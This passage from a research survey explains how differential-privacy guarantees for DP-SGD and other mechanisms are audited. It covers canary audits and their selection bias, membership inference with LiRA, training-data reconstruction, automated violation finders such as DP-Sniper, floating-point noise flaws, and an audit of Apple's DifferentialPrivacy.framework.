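One possible explanation is that the filtered algorithm leaks much less than its proof allows. Another, which Modi and colleagues acknowledge, is that current audits have a "blind spot", because auditors choose canaries that stand out and the filter removes whatever stands out. An epsilon near zero for a canary that the filter has removed is weak evidence about the examples that remain. Modi and colleagues also tried canaries designed to evade the filter, and the filter still lowered the result. But they trained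 from ordinary starting parameters, not the worst-case ones that had made earlier audits much stronger. Differential privacy must also hold for every possible dataset, including one with enough conspicuous decoys to use up the filter's quota and leave the canary in place. The blind spot therefore seems the more likely explanation for the worst case, though the protection may well be real for typical datasets.

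### Are the certified numbers valid?

A distinguisher compares a model's score, such as its loss on the canary, to a threshold. Each threshold has its own error rates and so its own lower bound. If the auditor fixes the threshold in advance, a 95% lower bound is too high in at most 5% of audits. Many auditors instead compute the bound at every threshold and report the highest, which is likely to come from a threshold where the attack made unusually few errors by luck.

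Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect on simulated scores from two Gaussians, where they knew the true μ. With μ = 2, the reported bound exceeded the truth in 8.9% of audits with 1,000 scores from each Gaussian and in 19.4% with 10,000. More data therefore made false alarms more frequent, even though the inflated bounds moved closer to the valid ones.

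Some auditors knew about the problem and thought it harmless. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues call such a bound "technically not valid", but point out that under Gaussian differential privacy every threshold gives the same μ. That holds only with unlimited data. Cebere and colleagues argue that the guarantee covers any choice of threshold. It does, but it limits the true error rates, and a finite sample can look better than those. There was a visible warning sign in the fine-tuning audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro: the highest of five runs gave 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28 at theoretical epsilons of 1, 2 and 4. (Annamalai is also an author of the 2026 correction.)

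As a default correction, Dorseuil and colleagues recommend dividing the scores into five parts. The auditor chooses a threshold on one part and computes the bound on the other four, repeats this with each part in turn, and reports the highest of the five bounds. Reporting the highest is valid because each bound has 99% confidence, so the chance that any of the five is too high is at most 5%.

They re-ran several published audits and compared the original method with the best of the valid ones:

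| Audit | Theoretical epsilon | Original method | Valid method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (all steps visible, CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −93% |
| | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 | −41% |
| | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 | −15% |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro (last layer only, CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | −74% |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 | −21% |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | −12% |
| Cebere and colleagues (final model only, housing data) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | −32% |
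| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 | −7% |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 | −5% |

Removing bias explains only part of the reduction. The valid methods are also more cautious than they need to be. In the simulations, they gave too high a bound in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The attacks are as strong as before, and more observations should raise the valid bounds. But the claim of near-tightness on ordinary data now has weaker certified support. At theoretical epsilons of 4 and above, the re-run of the 2023 audit reaches 46% to 75% of the theoretical value, compared with 78% to 88% originally.

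Dorseuil and colleagues list the 2021 paper among those that don't clearly state how they chose the threshold. Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite it as an example of choosing the threshold on the same data. If it did so, its results from 1,000 runs are the most doubtful. The bound of 3.6 at epsilon = 4 comes from a million runs, so any inflation there is probably small.

### Auditing with a single training run

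Even 200 training runs are too expensive for a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, used many canaries in one run instead of many runs. The auditor flips a coin for each of, say, 5,000 canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, then trains one model. The attacker guesses "included" for the highest-scoring canaries and "left out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.

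The scores all come from the same model, so they aren't independent and the Clopper-Pearson method doesn't apply. Differential privacy still limits how many guesses can be right. When delta is 0, the attacker can do no better than if each guess were independent and right as often as the original guessing game allows. The auditor reports the largest epsilon that the number of correct guesses rules out.

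The savings come with looser bounds. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated this audit on CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 8, with an attacker who saw every step, they got a bound of 3.57. The original method had the same selection problem, because it tried several numbers of guesses and kept the best. Correcting for this lowered the bound to 3.09. A 2025 refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, which uses Gaussian differential privacy, gave 5.18, or 4.39 after correction. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), by Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, improves one-run audits for attackers who can see inside the training process, and it avoids the selection problem by not choosing a threshold. One-run audits of the final model alone are still far from tight.

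### False claims and a gap in the proof

Audits have also caught mistakes. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a published variant of DP-SGD using only its final models. It showed that the implementation was wrong and that its true epsilon was much higher than its developers reported.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues planted three bugs in code with a claimed epsilon of 1.27 to see which methods would find them. One version clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The standard formula gave a lower bound below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained, while the Gaussian formula gave more than 35. Another version drew its noise from only 100 possible random seeds, and the standard formula missed the violation. A similar error had appeared in the official DP-SGD example for JAX, Google's machine learning library. The last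 version added too little noise. The Gaussian method detected this when the true epsilon was 1.57, whereas the older methods missed it even at 2.17. An inflated lower bound would do most harm when the excess is this small, since it could also make correct code appear to violate its claim.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, report an error in the standard analysis. The proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but DP-SGD then divides that sum by the batch size or the expected batch size. If the code computes this divisor from the dataset, adding one record slightly changes the divisor and therefore the amount of noise on every parameter. The change is tiny for any one parameter, but an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. For a full batch of B examples and a model with n parameters, the cases with and without the added record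 are roughly √(2n)/B standard deviations apart. With 4,096 examples and 10 million parameters, that is about 1.1 standard deviations from a single step, not counting what the gradient itself reveals.

Wang and colleagues audited four published methods, three of which rely on Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, and found that all four leaked more than their stated guarantees allow. They used small datasets to limit costs, and one extra record changes the divisor most when the dataset is small. In principle, the flaw is simple to fix. If the developer sets the divisor in advance, regardless of the data, dividing by it reveals nothing new.

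Given this finding, the main result of the 2021 paper still holds, but it covers fewer cases. Audits such as the 2023 one attacked the sum before division. For that sum, the theoretical epsilon is still nearly tight, so a better proof can't lower it by much. But when code takes its divisor from the data, the true leakage may exceed that epsilon.

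## How have other papers at the symposium tested privacy claims?

Other papers at the symposium have tested how many people an attacker could identify in practice, how much the attacker could learn about them, and whether software draws its random noise correctly. An audit of DP-SGD doesn't measure the first two, and it usually assumes the noise is drawn correctly. Some papers also present general-purpose tools that look for violations in algorithms much simpler than DP-SGD.

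### How many people can an attacker identify?

For several years after Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine learning models, most researchers judged attacks by their average accuracy. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), presented at the symposium in 2022, Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure. An attack can have an accuracy close to 50% and still be right about most of the few examples it flags, as the weakest attacker in the 2021 audit was. An attack with higher accuracy can also be wrong more often about the examples it flags.

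Carlini and colleagues report an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because an attack can do better than chance overall without reliably identifying training data. For example, a simple attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier guessed that the images with the lowest loss were in the training data, and it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. For the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they were not in the training data.

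Loss alone is a poor guide because some images are easy. A model may have a low loss on a typical photograph of a horse that it never saw in training. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by working out what to expect for each image separately:

1. The attacker trains shadow models (256 for CIFAR-10) on random halves of the data, so that each image is in the training data of half the models.
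2. For each image, the attacker records the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on the image and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. The attacker queries the target model, and divides the likelihood of its value under the first Gaussian by the likelihood under the second. If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker guesses that the image was in the training data.

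If the two Gaussians are accurate, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no other test of the same value can find more members at the same false positive rate. Assuming a Gaussian shape also lets the attacker estimate rare outcomes from a few hundred models, and Gaussian differential privacy helps an auditor in a similar way.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10. The best earlier attack found 2.2%, and the 2017 attack by Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 27.6%, compared with 7.4% for the best earlier attack. A training algorithm that allows a true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1% must have an epsilon of at least about 4.4. These models were trained without differential privacy. Carlini and colleagues also report a true positive rate of 2.2% at a false positive rate of 0.001%, but that figure is much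 less certain because, with 25,000 non-members and ten repetitions, this false positive rate corresponds to two or three false alarms in total.

In an appendix, they ran LiRA against models trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. Clipping the gradients without adding noise weakened the attack considerably. Adding a very small amount of noise (σ = 0.2) reduced it to chance, even though the provable epsilon at that setting is enormous. At a clipping threshold of 5, this noise lowered the model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.1%.

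This seems to support the old hope that a model with a huge epsilon may be safe in practice, which Nasr and colleagues had rejected in general in their 2021 audit. But the experiment measured only the average leakage of ordinary photographs to someone who can only query the model, and Carlini and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. In another experiment, without differential privacy, they added 1,000 images with random labels to the 50,000 ordinary ones, and the mislabelled images were far easier to detect in the training data. Someone whose record is unusual may therefore be much more exposed than average.

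Unlike audits that plant canaries, LiRA requires no change to the target model's training and can show which real records are most at risk.

### Can an attacker recover a training example?

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022), also from the 2022 symposium, considers an attacker who tries to recover a whole training example, not just the single bit of whether an example was in the training set. This attacker knows every other training example, the finished model's parameters, and the training algorithm with all its settings. The attacker may also have similar data, such as other images of the same kind. Differential privacy assumes much the same attacker, except that the attacker only has to choose between two candidates for the missing example.

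For logistic regression and similar models, the attack needs only arithmetic. If training has reached the optimum without regularisation, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the attacker can compute the missing example's gradient from the known ones. That gradient is the example's features, x, multiplied by the model's error on the example, e. Such models normally have an intercept, so the first feature is always 1 and the first entry of the gradient is e. Dividing the gradient by e gives x exactly. The attack works whether or not the model has overfitted.

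Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained thousands of shadow models, each on the known data plus a different extra image. They then trained another network to reconstruct the extra image from a model's parameters. On MNIST, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0089 per pixel, compared with 0.0232 for the most similar image the attacker already had. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.0049 and 0.0291.

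The main experiments made the attack easier by removing the randomness from training. Every step used all the data, and the attacker knew the starting parameters. When the attacker didn't know them, the error on MNIST rose to 0.0695 and the attack failed, even with five million shadow models.

Balle and colleagues then trained MNIST models with a full-batch version of DP-SGD, with delta set to 10⁻⁵. This stopped the reconstructions with a negligible loss of accuracy, even at values of epsilon far too large to rule out membership inference. With more noise, the attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the ones it was trying to reconstruct.

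The attack may simply have been too weak, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess would be close enough without seeing the model. If the trainer had used some unrelated record in place of the target, the model would be no help, and the chance of success would be at most κ. By the definition of differential privacy with delta at 0, using the real target can raise this by a factor of at most e^ε. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most

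κ · e^ε

This protection depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows only that an image is a point in a ball of radius 1 with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and a guess within 1/2 of that point counts as a success, then κ is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about e⁻⁵⁴³, and success is extremely unlikely even at epsilon = 500. But if the attacker has narrowed the target down to 1,000 equally likely photographs, κ is 0.001, and the bound is uninformative once epsilon reaches 6.9. Real attackers usually know much about what an image should look like, so the first calculation is far too optimistic as a guide to choosing epsilon.

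### Can a tool find violations automatically?

DP-Sniper, which Bichsel, Steffen and colleagues presented at the symposium in 2021, tests an algorithm using only its outputs. Like the earlier tool by Ding and colleagues, it looks for a set of outputs that comes up too often on one of two inputs, but it uses machine learning to find the set:

1. It runs the algorithm many times on each of two neighbouring inputs.
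2. It trains a classifier, either logistic regression or a small neural network, to estimate the probability that a given output came from the first input.
3. It ranks the outputs by this probability and sets a threshold that only about 1% of the outputs from the second input exceed. All outputs above the threshold form the set S.
4. It runs the algorithm again on both inputs and counts how often the output falls in S. It then computes a lower confidence limit on the frequency for the first input and an upper limit for the second. The logarithm of their ratio is a lower bound on epsilon.

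If the bound exceeds the claimed epsilon, the tool has certified a violation. The last step uses fresh runs, so a bad classifier can make the bound weak but not invalid. Using fresh runs also avoids the selection bias in many audits of DP-SGD.

Outputs rarer than the 1% in the third step might reveal a larger ratio, but the tool would need many more runs to count them reliably. The 1% also limits the result. If S has a probability of 1% on the second input, the ratio can't exceed 100, so the bound can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) shows the effect on randomised response, a simple algorithm that sometimes replaces the true answer with a random one. At epsilon = 32, DP-Sniper's median bound was only 3.12 after 600 runs.

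Bichsel and colleagues reported that their tool, DP-Sniper, found bounds up to 12.4 times as high as those of earlier tools and ran 15.5 times as fast. They also tested a straightforward implementation of the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a distribution with a sharper peak than a Gaussian. The implementation's claimed epsilon was 0.1, but they used DP-Sniper to show that the true value was above 0.25. The mechanism was mathematically correct, but the computer's rounding of the noise had broken the guarantee.

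Later tools used different statistical methods. In *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (2021), presented at the symposium in 2022, Askin, Kutta and Dette object that DP-Sniper relies on particular kinds of classifier. They instead estimate how likely each output is on the two inputs and look for the largest ratio. *Eureka*, by Lu and colleagues, from the 2024 symposium, links estimating epsilon to finding the best possible classifier, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the classifier's quality. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a library from Google, combines several tests with methods that search for revealing datasets. One of its test cases is an average whose noise depends on the exact number of records, a mistake much like the one Wang and colleagues found in implementations of DP-SGD. DP-Sniper did not finish running on the library's test cases, even with small samples.

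These tools can find mistakes that nobody suspected, because they need no theory of how an algorithm might fail. They suit simple algorithms much better than neural network training, mainly because training takes so much longer. Adding noise to a count 100,000 times takes very little time, but 100,000 training runs would take about 500 days on Nasr and colleagues' 24 GPUs at the speed of their first experiment. The output would also be a list of thousands or millions of parameters, and the classifier would have to learn which of them matter. An auditor who understands DP-SGD can plant a canary and know where to look for its effect. DP-Sniper also tests only guarantees with a delta of 0, which DP-SGD's Gaussian noise does not satisfy at any epsilon.

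One way around the cost is to test the parts of a program separately. Erb and Fitzsimons, in *Privacy in theory, bugs in practice*, describe a project that did this for 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, and found 13 violations. (It appeared at a different conference, the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium.)

### Does the software add the noise that the proof assumes?

Privacy proofs treat noise as a real number with unlimited digits, but a computer can represent only some numbers, and its random number generator can produce only some of those. Suppose an attacker sees the noisy answer and knows that the true answer is either 0 or 1. Subtracting each candidate from the noisy answer gives the noise the program would have added if that candidate were true. If the generator cannot produce one of these values, the attacker can rule out that candidate with certainty. Ilya Mironov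 demonstrated the problem for Laplace noise in 2011.

Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, presented at the symposium in 2022, extended the attack to Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD uses. Many programs produce Gaussian values in pairs. In one common method, the program draws two random whole numbers, u₁ and u₂, below some large number R, and computes

r = (2u₁/R − 1)² + (2u₂/R − 1)²

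It repeats this until r is between 0 and 1, then turns the result into two noise values, s₁ and s₂, which satisfy s₁² + s₂² = −2 ln r. An attacker who has a candidate for both values can therefore recover r as exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2) and multiply it by R². If the candidate is right, the result must be a whole number, apart from rounding errors.

Jin and colleagues tested the attack on DP-SGD in Opacus, using an MNIST model with 26,010 parameters. Opacus is built on PyTorch, a machine learning library that generates its noise by a similar method. The attacker sees the noisy gradient of one batch, as the central server does in some forms of federated learning, and has to decide which of two batches produced it. The two batches differ in one image. The attacker checks every parameter and chooses the batch for which more of the noise values are possible.

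The attacker guessed correctly up to 92.56% of the time. That accuracy in the guessing game requires an epsilon of at least about 2.5, while the claimed values were between 0.1 and 0.68. The attack became more successful as the noise increased, because representable numbers are further apart at larger values. But it worked only when the canary stood out; in the successful tests, the canary was the only 0 in a batch of handwritten digits. When the canary was an ordinary image in a mixed batch, the attacker did no better than chance.

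A standard audit of DP-SGD would miss this flaw because its distinguisher measures the loss on the canary or how strongly the gradient points in the canary's direction, whereas the evidence here is in the last few digits of each number. The Opacus developers proposed a fix after Jin and colleagues notified them.

Another remedy is to use only whole-number noise. Jin and colleagues found a different weakness in two implementations of this idea, one of them from Google. Both took longer to generate larger noise, so someone who times the program can estimate how much noise it added. Averages over millions of runs show this clearly, but the results of the full attack, on the sum of a column in a credit database, don't show that timing gave the attacker any advantage. The attack picked the right dataset 69.15% of the time at epsilon = 1 and up to 99.65% of the time at higher values, the largest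 of which was 10. An attacker who ignored the timing and chose the dataset whose true sum was closer to the output would be right 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) of the time, which is 69.7% at epsilon = 1 and 99.66% at epsilon = 10.

### Apple's data collection

Rounding flaws like these later turned up in Apple's operating systems. *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (Chourasia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2026 symposium. Unlike audits of DP-SGD or other model training, it concerns the usage data that Apple devices send to the company, such as websites visited in Safari, keyboard events and health-related reports. Apple has said since 2016 that differential privacy protects this data. In the usual arrangement, each device adds noise to its own report before sending it, so Apple never receives the exact value.

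Apple's claim is hard to check because the company hasn't published the code. An earlier study, *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), decompiled the software and examined its configuration files. According to 9to5Mac, the researchers found an epsilon of 6 on macOS and 14 on iOS 10. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called a value of 14 per day "relatively pointless". That study examined whether Apple had chosen a reasonable epsilon, while Chourasia and colleagues tested whether the software provides the chosen one.

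Researchers reverse engineered the programs in macOS Sonoma 14.2 and Sequoia 15.6 and worked out how the operating system calls them. They then wrote software to run Apple's code directly and compared its outputs with the advertised guarantees. Running the shipped code matters because a reimplementation based on a published description could easily leave out the bugs.

Chourasia and colleagues found violations in 5 of the 9 mechanisms they audited. The violations affect 87% of the data collection in Sonoma and 68% in Sequoia, though these figures don't measure how much data has been exposed. Every mechanism that relied on floating-point noise failed to meet its advertised guarantee because its noise generator had known vulnerabilities.

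For some data, Apple uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method meant to reveal only totals over many devices. In some of these configurations, Apple had switched off the noise on the device, so anyone with access to the logs before aggregation could read individual records without analyzing rounding. Chourasia and colleagues also found iPhone logs that had leaked onto the public internet, and showed that it was possible to decode private information from them, including Safari domains and emoji use. Apple doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the audit.
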